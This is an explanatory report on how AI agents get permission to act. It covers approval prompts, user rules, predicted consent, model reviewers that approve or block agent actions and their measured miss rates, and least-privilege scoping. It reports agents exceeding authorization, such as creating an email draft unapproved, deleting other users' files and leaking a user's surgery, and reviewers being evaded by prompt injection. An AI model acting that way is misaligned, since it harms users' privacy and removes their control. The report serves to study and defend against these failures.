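Wang and colleagues also examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Of these, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 let users write rules. They found none that used a model to check each action against the user's request. They take this as evidence that companies have learned to rely on people, but companies may also like approval prompts because they are easy to build and leave the user responsible for the outcome.

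### Contextual integrity

A well-developed theory, contextual integrity, supports the idea that the right answer depends on the situation. Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of information technology, argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that information should move according to the norms of the setting it belongs to, such as medicine or education. Under this theory, privacy differs from secrecy. A tenant who gives a landlord details of their finances loses no privacy, because landlords are expected to ask.

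Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five parameters: who sends it, who receives it, who it is about, what type of information it is, and the "transmission principle" (the conditions under which it passes). Anyone comparing a flow with the norms needs to know all five. The table applies them to the assistant's reply to the venue, assuming the operation is the user's own.

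| Parameter | In the assistant's reply | A change that could alter the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user, through the assistant | The clinic writes to the venue |
| Recipient | The venue's manager | The manager is the user's sister |
| Subject | The user | The operation is the user's father's |
| Type of information | A preferred date and the fact of an operation | Only the date |
| Transmission principle | Volunteered without the user's knowledge | The user wanted step-free access and agreed to say why |

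People who book a party expect to give the venue a date but not their medical history. The user could still have good reasons to mention the operation, and several of the changes in the table depend on facts that the user knows and the software may not have.

However, the theory doesn't imply that the user should always decide. Nissenbaum's norms are those of a society rather than one person, and she treats consent as only one possible transmission principle. She criticizes "notice and choice", under which a company respects privacy as long as it tells people about a practice and lets them refuse. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer notices wouldn't fix this model, because it assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they choose.

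People who favour user control can reply that norms have gaps. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) points out that there may be no norm for a particular flow of information, and that it can then be indeterminate whether the flow is appropriate. For example, society has had little time to settle what an assistant may tell a venue. When the information is about the user, asking the user is a reasonable way to fill the gap. Nissenbaum accepts the subject's consent as a general rule in limited settings, such as an app for use among friends.

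Letting the user decide is much less reasonable when the information is about someone else. If the operation is the father's, the user's approval doesn't mean the father approves. Michael and Roesner raise a similar problem with customer-service agents, which act for many people with conflicting aims. Such an agent can't let whoever is writing to it decide what it may disclose.

### Prompts and rules

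With a permission prompt, the user decides just before the agent acts. The user has the most information then, since the message is written and the recipient is known. But prompts work only if the user is present, reads them, and can tell from them what the agent will do.

With a rule set in advance, the user decides whether the agent may always take a certain kind of action, must ask each time, or may never take it. The user can be away while the agent works, but has to foresee which actions will come up. The same rule also applies to every action of that kind, including ones it may not suit. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people without a software background set one standing rule for each type of consequence before a simulated day of agent actions.

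Suppose the party's host allows the assistant to search mail, requires approval for sending and forbids deletion. The assistant can find the medical letter without asking the host, but must show the host its reply before sending it. If the host had forbidden sending, the surgery would have stayed private, but the assistant couldn't have answered the venue. The host probably wants a rule against telling people outside the family about health matters. That rule depends on a message's content and recipient, but Claude's connector settings apply to tools.

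Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that allows narrower rules. A user can write "grant access to calendar for July", and a language model converts this into a formal permission that the user reviews and can edit before it takes effect. The user has to judge whether the formal version matches what they meant, and the conversion can go wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a different system, AgentSpec, whose automatically generated rules included only 71% of the constraints needed.

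Many products don't convert the user's rules and instead have the agent read them as ordinary text. The model that might misbehave is then also the one applying the rules, which Wang and colleagues liken to "asking the agent to promise to behave". This may be why Robb's instruction to Muse to stop sharing his address failed.

### From phones to agents

Phone makers faced the same choice between asking early and asking late. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions at install time, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. People had to decide before using the app, when they couldn't easily tell why a torch app needed their contacts. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to request sensitive access while running. Someone who taps a camera button and then sees a request for the camera can usually tell why, and can refuse without losing the rest of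 the app.

Wu and colleagues think users need permissions to control agents, but that conventional permission models don't suit agents. Connecting a mailbox through OAuth has the same weakness as the old install screen, because the user agrees to a fixed set of rights before knowing what the agent will need. The IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), a working draft on what agents would need from authorization systems, includes requests made at the moment access is needed, authority that depends on an event or a time, and limits such as a spending cap.

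Asking at runtime is also harder with agents. A phone user typically triggers a request by tapping something, so the reason is on the screen. An agent's requests come from steps the model chose, perhaps while the user is doing something else. Wang and colleagues note that a single instruction to a coding agent, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of permission prompts. Phone prompts also mostly concern access to something, such as the contact list. In the party example, a prompt about mailbox access would have appeared before the assistant wrote to the venue, so it couldn't have warned the user about the reply.

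### What five agents let users decide

Michael and Roesner tested how much users could control in practice. In late May and early June 2026, they set up five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, using accounts created for the purpose. The five were the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and two agents that work with files on the user's computer, Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers explored the menus, granted a few permissions where they could, and asked the agents to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They then repeated the tasks under each available setting.

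| Agent | What the user could set | Who approved actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | The user, but Claude sometimes inferred approval |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, such as reading or deleting files | The user, through prompts |
| ChatGPT chat | No approval in advance | The user, for every action that needed permission |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Nothing | No one outside the agent |
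| Codex | Prompts, or automatic review for the whole session | The user, unless automatic review was on |

At least three times in June and July, Michael and Roesner reproduced the case in which Claude created an email draft without approval. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They attribute it to an automatic review that Claude applied without telling the user. This review resembles a kind of check that Wang and colleagues had not found in any product. Users who wanted to be asked every time had no setting for that and could only block the tool.

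Codex disclosed its automatic review more clearly and left it off by default, but users couldn't turn it on for only some tools. ChatGPT's chat mode sometimes overruled the user in the other direction. When Michael and Roesner asked it to send an email worded like a prompt injection, it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. They conclude that frequent permission prompts can make users seem to be in control while the software makes some of the decisions itself. Their tests covered few tasks, so the results show that these things happened but not how often.

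Both companies have since changed their products. As of 2 December, Anthropic's connector guide mentioned an option that makes Claude ask before each use of a chosen tool in chat and Cowork, which appears to be the setting that was missing in June. According to Hartherz's *Claude*, a developer's instructions for read-only connectors, "Needs approval" still doesn't guarantee a prompt, because it counts as permission when auto mode is on.

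Anthropic's defaults have moved away from asking users for approval. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the company's browser extension: "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". The automatic mode is the default when the extension's side panel runs as a Cowork session. Newer versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can also start in auto mode, whereas earlier versions started in manual mode.

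The Chrome guide says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in "Skip all approvals" mode, but also that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode before entering potentially sensitive information into a website. A user who chooses "Skip all approvals" can't tell from the guide whether Claude would ask before typing their address into a form.

At work, the person using an agent may not be the one who decides what it can do. According to PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can allow all of an app's actions, only those that read data, or a custom selection. With a custom selection, they can also choose whether actions added later start switched on. Keeping new actions off would have helped people whose Gmail connector gained the ability to send. In Claude, an organization's owners can restrict a connector's actions, and members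 can't override those restrictions.

The results for ChatGPT's agent mode may soon be out of date. *The Agentic Web Summer*, by nekuda, reported in July that OpenAI is closing its Atlas browser and moving the same capability into ChatGPT and Codex.

Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang studied 18 commercial web agents in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, published in April 2026. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, they found that permissions were too coarse and that options to withdraw them were missing or deceptive. They also reported the mismatch mentioned earlier, in which the authorizations that take effect are broader than the ones users select. With 18 agents in the study, these problems are unlikely to be limited to Anthropic and OpenAI.

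### What a prompt should show

Prompts could be much more informative than they are. Nissenbaum reports that in two large studies, people interpreted descriptions of data practices in different ways when one of the five parameters was missing. "Allow Claude to send an email?" leaves out most of them. For the party, a useful prompt would show four things:

- **Data:** the full reply, with a note that the remark about surgery comes from a medical letter.
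- **Recipient:** the venue's address, and anyone else who will receive a copy.
- **Duration:** whether approval covers this message or future ones too.
- **Reversibility:** that the user can't take the message back once it is sent.

Ordinary code should copy the message and the address from the tool call. If the model wrote the description instead, text planted in an email could make the description misleading as well.

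The weak point in Robb's prompt was duration, because users could grant permission only for one use or permanently. The Chrome extension offers similar choices. "Allow all for this website" limits where Claude can act, but doesn't specify which data it may enter there.

Whether an action can be undone affects when an agent should ask for approval, as well as what the prompt should show. In a blog post on approval prompts, Blake Crosley argues that an agent should ask just before the "commit point", where it moves from work it can undo to an action with lasting effects, such as sending a message or publishing a page. Existing prompts don't always make that distinction. Claude asks by default before it shares, moves or trashes a file in Google Drive, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*. A user can usually restore a trashed file, but can't undo sharing a document once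 someone has read it.

One of Anthropic's newer prompts does separate using data from releasing it. When a task in a shared channel needs a user's connectors, Claude shows that user a private prompt. If the user chooses "Allow", Claude can use the connectors but checks with the user before posting anything that looks sensitive. "Allow with review" also lets the user review results before they reach the channel. The chief financial officer in the earlier example could have used such a review to keep salary figures out of a reply.

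A prompt at the commit point does not prevent leaks through actions nobody has recognized as outbound. PromptArmor warns that tools labelled read-only, such as web search, can still send data out. If the user has approved all reading in advance, the earlier search that mentioned hip surgery would run without a prompt.

### Whether asking defeats the purpose

People use agents to save themselves work, and approval prompts add some work back. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* makes this criticism of Claude Code's manual setting, under which "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". If users respond by approving everything, the prompts take time without protecting anyone.

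Wang and colleagues accept that the burden is unsustainable but want to redesign the prompts rather than remove people from the decision. They compare prompts to browser warnings about insecure websites, which most people ignored in the 2000s. More people heeded the warnings after researchers simplified the wording, showed fewer of them and made the safe choice automatic. The comparison supports clearer prompts, but the automatic choice may not carry over. A browser can default to leaving a suspicious website because that is right for nearly everyone, whereas the case for asking users about disclosures assumes that no single answer suits everyone.

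A better answer is for the agent to ask less often and at more useful times. The party assistant doesn't need approval for each mailbox search, as long as the user sees the reply before it goes out. Wang and colleagues cite RTBAS, a research system that asks only about riskier actions. In controlled experiments, it stopped all targeted attacks with a 2% loss in the agent's usefulness. Asking less often works less well if the assistant also searches the web, because every query could then leak data, and asking about each one raises the original objection again.

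Agents can also get approval before they start, while the user is still thinking about the task. In the manual mode of the older side panel in Anthropic's Chrome extension, Claude listed the websites it meant to use and its planned approach, and the user could approve or change the plan. Claude then worked within the plan and asked again only before sensitive steps or for a site that wasn't on the list. The Cowork version replacing it has no such plan, and in manual mode Claude asks before each action. A user who finds that tiresome can switch to one of the other two modes or allow everything on a website, though Claude still asks before sensitive steps there.

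In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of involving users. User input improved privacy and security, and automated help reduced the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every situation. Simulated users answered the prompts, so the results depend on how realistically the simulation reproduced people's fatigue with being asked.

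## The view that software should decide for the user

A user who asks an assistant to set a date for a party doesn't expect to approve every message it opens. Wu and colleagues argue that agents use more data while they work than anyone can reasonably review, so software has to make many of the decisions for the user. They cite research on voice assistants that found people want control but dislike frequent prompts.

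Writing rules in advance doesn't solve the problem either. *Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) argues that handwritten rules and confirmation prompts were adequate when programs did a few things in a few settings, but that general assistants will work in far more settings.

Supporters of automation want software to reach the decision the user would have made with enough time and attention. They can also point to what people do when they get too many permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.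 For these users, the realistic alternative to an automated decision is that the agent acts without any check.

Software can decide for a user in two main ways. It can predict the user's choice, usually from past choices or the current request, or it can use a model reviewer, a second language model that approves or blocks each action. Prediction is mostly a research idea so far. Five of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed predict permissions from context, such as the user's request. Wu and colleagues' system learns from the user's earlier decisions.

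### Predicting the user's choice

To collect decisions to learn from, Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions in which the assistant asked permission to give certain types of data to a tool. For each type, they could share it always, share it this time, refuse this time, or refuse always. In five questions, the assistant also requested data the task didn't need. The questions came from a pool of 65 that covered eight areas of life, including health, finance and travel.

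Participants chose to always share data in 56% of cases involving entertainment, but in only 22% involving finance. Individuals were often consistent within an area. About 70% of pairs of participants who saw the same requests also had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. A system can therefore use a person's past decisions to predict later ones, and fill gaps with other people's decisions.

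The predictor has one part for each pattern. The first is OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model that works from the user's own history. Its input describes the user's age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy, and lists earlier decisions, each with the request, the tool, the type of data and the user's answer. The model predicts how the user would answer a new request and gives a confidence score. Because it learns from examples in its input, it can handle a new type of data without retraining.

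The second part predicts a user's answer from the answers of similar users. It uses collaborative filtering, the method shops use to recommend what similar customers bought. Each user *u* and each permission request *r* is represented as a list of numbers, **e**ᵤ and **e**ᵣ. Training repeatedly averages each list with those of its neighbours, so users who answered alike end up with similar lists. The score for a new request is the dot product **e**ᵤ · **e**ᵣ, and a score above a set threshold means "share".

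Wu and colleagues combined the two parts by adding the second part's most reliable predictions to the language model's input as recommendations. For example, a recommendation might be to withhold the user's social security number from a tax tool. The most reliable predictions covered 35% of requests. Adding the less reliable ones made the combined system worse, partly because the language model tended to follow recommendations even when they were wrong.

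### The errors in 100 decisions

For the test, Wu and colleagues used 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, 5,244 to share and 2,319 to refuse. They trained the system on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until they had tested it on every question once. The combined system matched the user's decision 85.1% of the time. It shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused, and refused in 14.8% of the cases where the user had agreed.

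Those two rates are nearly equal, but users agreed more often than they refused. In 100 decisions with the same mix, users would agree about 69 times and refuse about 31 times. The system would share wrongly about 5 times (15.2% of 31) and refuse needlessly about 10 times (14.8% of 69). The table repeats the calculation for users with a shorter history.

| Past requests the system could learn from | Accuracy | Wrongful shares per 100 | Needless refusals per 100 |
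|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 9 | 24 |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 8 | 14 |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 5 | 10 |

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of these predictions. A program that shared everything would have been right on 69.3% of the decisions, more than the predictor without history, but it would have wrongly shared data in the other 30.7%. Wrongful sharing is also worse than needless refusal, because the user can usually correct a refusal by supplying the data but can't take back data already shared. If an agent made 20 such decisions a day, even the best version of the predictor would wrongly share something about once a day.

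The system's accuracy rises to 94.4% when it decides only the cases it is confident about, but those cases make up only 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and prompt the user for the other 74. Wu and colleagues favour this kind of division, in which people handle the uncertain cases.

Real requests may also be harder to predict than the ones in the test. Wu and colleagues tested predictions only against "always" and "never" answers, which on average made up only about 45% of the answers. In the rest, participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The test therefore measured how well the system predicts people who have made up their minds. It also seems to have left out requests for data the task didn't need, like the one for the medical letter in the party example.

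The system's accuracy varied widely between users. It made no errors for 13% of participants, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. For one person, it was right only 49% of the time. That participant shared data readily for travel and health but not for shopping, finance or social life, so decisions in one area misled the system about another. The system was always right about hobbies but did poorly on some sensitive data. It was right about payment details only 59% of the time, mostly because it refused to share them when users would have agreed. Wrongful sharing was most common in social matters, where it reached 23%.

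Even a perfect predictor would copy its users' mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they shared it 78% of the time. The predictor can also assess only data that something has already identified. The party assistant mentioned the surgery in passing in an ordinary email, so another program would first have had to detect that the email contained health information.

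### Turning one decision into a rule

A prediction applies to one request at a time. Janus, the test system built by Brigham and colleagues, includes a permission assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found in tests with simulated users that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

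In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone writes to ask an agent for the details of a family reunion. The writer may or may not be a relative, and perhaps only the user can tell. Suppose the user recognizes a cousin and approves, and the agent concludes that it may send reunion details to relatives who ask. The next request comes from a stranger who claims to be an uncle. The rule seems to cover this request, but it omits that the user approved the first one because they recognized the cousin.

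When a user lets an agent send a cousin an invitation, software could infer many different rules from that single "yes", because it doesn't show whether the recipient, the information or the occasion mattered. A rule limited to that cousin would rarely go wrong but would spare the user almost no prompts. A rule for all relatives would spare the user more prompts, but it would also cover a relative whom the user had good reason not to invite.

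### How a model reviewer works

Companies have mostly chosen the model reviewer. Meta's Sentinel does a similar job by checking Muse's outgoing actions, but the makers of two programming agents have published more about how their reviewers work and how often they fail.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the current project without review, since a programmer can usually reverse an edit. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the reviewer, unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

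The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because planted instructions would appear in them. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks information. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

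The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before deciding. It has more than 20 default rules for what to block, including destroying data, sending internal data outside, weakening security and bypassing safeguards. By default it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so it should stop an agent from posting a script on a public site to get help with a bug. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system involves the user again.

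In August 2026, Anthropic said the reviewer should never approve data exfiltration. A user who wants to send code or secrets to an outside service must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic now prohibits this kind of action outright instead of trying to work out what the user wants.

Codex starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but has no network access. Only requests to go beyond the sandbox need approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, turning on automatic review leaves the sandbox unchanged, but a separate agent answers those requests instead of the user. This reviewer weighs the user's intent, the context, the security policy and the likely harm, so it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, it can also read shortened tool results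 and run read-only queries.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, whereas manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

### How often reviewers are wrong

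A miss is a harmful or unauthorized action that the reviewer approves, and a false alarm is an acceptable action that it blocks. The makers published these rates in the spring of 2026:

| Reviewer | Test cases | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts at data exfiltration | 5.7% | |
| Claude Code | 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | | 0.4% |
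| Codex | Artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% | |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | |
| Codex | Requests that OpenAI's staff had approved | | 0.9% |

The two companies tested their reviewers on different cases, so the table can't show which reviewer is better. The 17% is based on only about 9 misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Reviewers can also be misled, and neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee.

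Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer takes this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the party assistant, taking the user's request to write to the venue as permission for everything in the email.

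Anthropic later commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. According to Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Claude's reviewer probably did little to stop the attacks, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models with permission checks switched off.

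### AmPermBench and unstated limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results from testing Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The requests differ in how explicit they are, how many objects they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. Some name a single job, while others mention only that some old jobs could use attention. For every request, a fixed rule determines which objects the agent may change, such as the user's own jobs for a particular ticket.

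The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected objects outside the permitted set. Auto mode let through 115 of these 142 (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (19.8%). The misses were partly due to file edits inside the project, which never reach the reviewer and made up 93 of the 253 actions. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

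These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic collected overreach from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues made their test hard by putting permitted and forbidden objects side by side. They didn't test data exfiltration, but the same gap could lead to leaks. If a company exempted edits to the user's own documents from review, an agent could add private details to a shared document unreviewed.

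In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three programming agents. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 unauthorized actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code, an agent from Alibaba. Three checks of the same 24 Claude Code actions missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so whether an action gets through depends partly on chance.

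Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tool results, which explains most of these misses. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approved. It is debatable whether approving this was a mistake, since nobody had told the reviewer about the limit.

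Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms fell too. Giving the reviewers more information about the files and jobs, but not the limits, didn't reduce misses overall, and neither did using stronger models for Codex and Qwen Code. When the agents themselves received the limits at the start, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs.

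This is a serious problem for the idea that software can work out what the user wants. A better model can't reliably infer a limit that the user never stated and the available data doesn't reveal. The improvement also depended on complete and correct limits, which Yang and colleagues took from the benchmark's answers. But someone asking an assistant to write to a venue probably won't think to add "and don't mention my health".

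Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will enforce it. In one run with the limits included, Codex's reviewer judged 30 actions to be poorly authorized and of medium risk, but still approved 16 of them. In its reasons, it usually mentioned that the effect was small or reversible. An email reviewer that reasoned this way might approve a brief remark about an operation, even if the user minded a great deal.

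Most of this evidence comes from programming. In late October, Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its Claude apps as the default, but the test results it gives are for Claude Code. They don't show how well the reviewer would judge what an assistant may tell a venue.

### Whether a prediction is consent

Even if the software correctly predicts that the user would have agreed to tell the venue about the surgery, the user still hasn't agreed. Someone who is asked can refuse, attach a condition or change their mind, and the user loses that chance when the software decides without asking.

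Supporters of automation can reply that a hurried click isn't consent either. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. To test how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of the time.

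The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. The experiment also comes from a company explaining why it had made auto mode the default. Even so, the gap is large, and most of those approvals are hard to describe as informed consent.

The reply shows that many clicks aren't consent, but it doesn't show that predictions are. If neither is, the better option is the one that produces fewer unwanted disclosures, and that depends on the decision. Almost everyone wants to block a clearly dangerous command, so a reviewer can get that right without knowing anything about the user. But people differ over whether a venue may learn about an operation. The experiment provides little evidence about such cases. The best evidence is Wu and colleagues' study, which found five wrongful shares in 100.

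However, users can consent to the delegation itself, as people do when they let a human assistant handle their mail without approving each letter. To consent to an AI reviewer in this way, users would need to know that it is deciding and roughly what it allows, and be able to switch it off. Products don't always meet these conditions. Michael and Roesner found that automatic reviewers offered little transparency or control, as with the email draft that Claude created without asking. Anthropic also made auto mode the default for people who hadn't chosen a mode, so some of them may never have decided to delegate.

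Even a deliberate choice to delegate can rest on a misunderstanding, as Robb's did.

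## The view that agents should be granted less

Some security researchers would rather remove an agent's access than judge how the agent uses it, because a reviewer can't enforce a limit nobody has stated. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, regardless of how it reasons.

Other safeguards depend on what happens while the agent works, such as whether the user reads the prompt or the reviewer knows what the user would mind. An assistant with no access to the medical letter cannot reveal the surgery, even if the user approves everything and planted text fools the model. Limiting access also leaves the user less to misunderstand. For example, Meta could have kept Robb's address from Muse until he accepted an offer. Before that, Muse could still have told buyers that the keyboard was available and bargained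 over the price, but it could not have given them his address, whatever Robb thought "Allow Always" meant.

### Why grants are broad

OAuth scopes work well for programs that always do the same thing. An app that tracks parcels may need permission to read a whole mailbox, but its code looks only for delivery notices. An agent has no code that limits it this way, because the model chooses each step. Auth0, which sells identity software, points out that conventional access controls are designed for either a person at a screen or a service with a fixed workflow, and that agents are neither.

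Finer scopes would help only partly. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope covers a type of operation, such as sending mail, whereas a task calls for an operation with specific inputs, such as sending a particular reply to a particular address. Google can't publish a separate scope for every combination of inputs.

Developers often request more access than they need, too. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding by Dimova and colleagues that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents make this more tempting because they are valued for handling unexpected tasks, so developers give them a wide range of tools and credentials at the start.

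*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their tools needed. It counted methods, the individual operations a service offers to other programs, and found six connectors that requested too much.

| Connector | Methods requested | Methods needed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
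| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

OpenAI presented ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their permissions allowed changing and deleting emails and events. Claude's Gmail connector requested exactly the permissions it needed. Both companies have since changed their connectors, so these findings describe late 2025. Requesting extra access is convenient for a company because it can add a feature later without sending users back to a consent screen.

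### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope to work out how much access a task needs. It runs between the agent and the user's services and holds the user's real credentials. The agent submits a plan listing its intended calls. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers them, prompts the user to approve any new ones, and then checks every call against what the user granted.

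MiniScope compares scopes by listing the methods each one authorizes. If one scope's methods are a subset of another's, it places the smaller scope below the larger. Scope names don't reliably show this hierarchy. In Outlook, for example, Mail.Read is not a subset of Mail.ReadWrite, despite their names.

Choosing the smallest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total. Suppose one call works with scope A, which covers three methods, or scope C, which covers four. Another call works with scope B, which covers three, or with C. Choosing call by call gives the agent A and B, a total of six methods, although C alone would support both calls with four. This kind of overlap is common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

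MiniScope therefore uses an integer linear program, a standard method for finding the cheapest combination of whole-number choices that meets a list of conditions. For each scope *v*, the variable *x*ᵥ is 1 if the user grants the scope and 0 otherwise. The program has to

minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

so that, for every call in the plan, the *x*ᵥ of the scopes that authorize it add up to at least 1. By default, a scope's cost is the number of methods it covers.

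The plan for the party errand has three calls: search the mailbox, open a message and send a reply. The table uses the four Gmail scopes described earlier, with made-up method counts.

| Scope | Variable | Methods (illustrative) | Search and open | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View messages | *x*₁ | 20 | Yes | No |
| Send | *x*₂ | 1 | No | Yes |
| Manage drafts and send | *x*₃ | 8 | No | Yes |
| Read, compose and send | *x*₄ | 40 | Yes | Yes |

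The program minimizes 20*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 8*x*₃ + 40*x*₄. Searching and opening each require *x*₁ + *x*₄ ≥ 1, and sending requires *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ ≥ 1. Granting "View messages" and "Send" gives the minimum, 21. "View messages" with "Manage drafts and send" would give 28, and the broadest scope alone would give 40. If the user had already granted "Manage drafts and send", MiniScope would fix *x*₃ at 1 and add only "View messages".

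This solution wouldn't have prevented the leak. The assistant can still read the medical letter and write to the venue about it, and the permissions it lost, such as managing drafts, played no part in the disclosure. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it has been granted, including by making the right call with the wrong inputs. They deliberately kept the permissions coarse to avoid overwhelming users with prompts.

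There may also be no smallest set, because two sets of scopes can both be sufficient without either containing the other. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found this for about 30% of tasks generated from Microsoft's published permissions and 3.2% of those generated from the resources in Google's. For example, an agent can read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two scopes. The first can change data and covers 286 methods in 10 services, while the second is read-only but covers 565 methods in 27 services. Counting methods, as MiniScope does by default, favours the first, but someone worried about damage would prefer the second. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which would give that person more to read.

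### Rules about a tool's inputs

A rule about a tool's inputs can be limited to the venue, which no Gmail scope can be. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses ordinary code to check every tool call against such rules. This enforcement is deterministic, meaning that under the same rules the same call always gets the same answer, whatever planted text the model has read. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the agent frameworks it audited let developers choose which tools an agent has, but don't check each call by default.

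A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool when its inputs meet certain conditions. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In slightly simplified notation, this rule lets the assistant write only to the venue:

```
allow send_email when {
  to.length == 1 and to[0] == "events@venue.example"
  and cc.length == 0 and bcc.length == 0
}
```

Suppose the assistant also has rules for searching and opening mail, but no others.

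| Call the assistant attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the venue the preferred date | Allowed |
| Send the venue the date, with a copy to a stranger | Blocked, because the copy field isn't empty |
| Email the medical letter to a stranger | Blocked, because the recipient is wrong |
| Open a page on the stranger's website | Blocked, because no rule allows opening pages |
| Send the venue the date and mention the surgery | Allowed |

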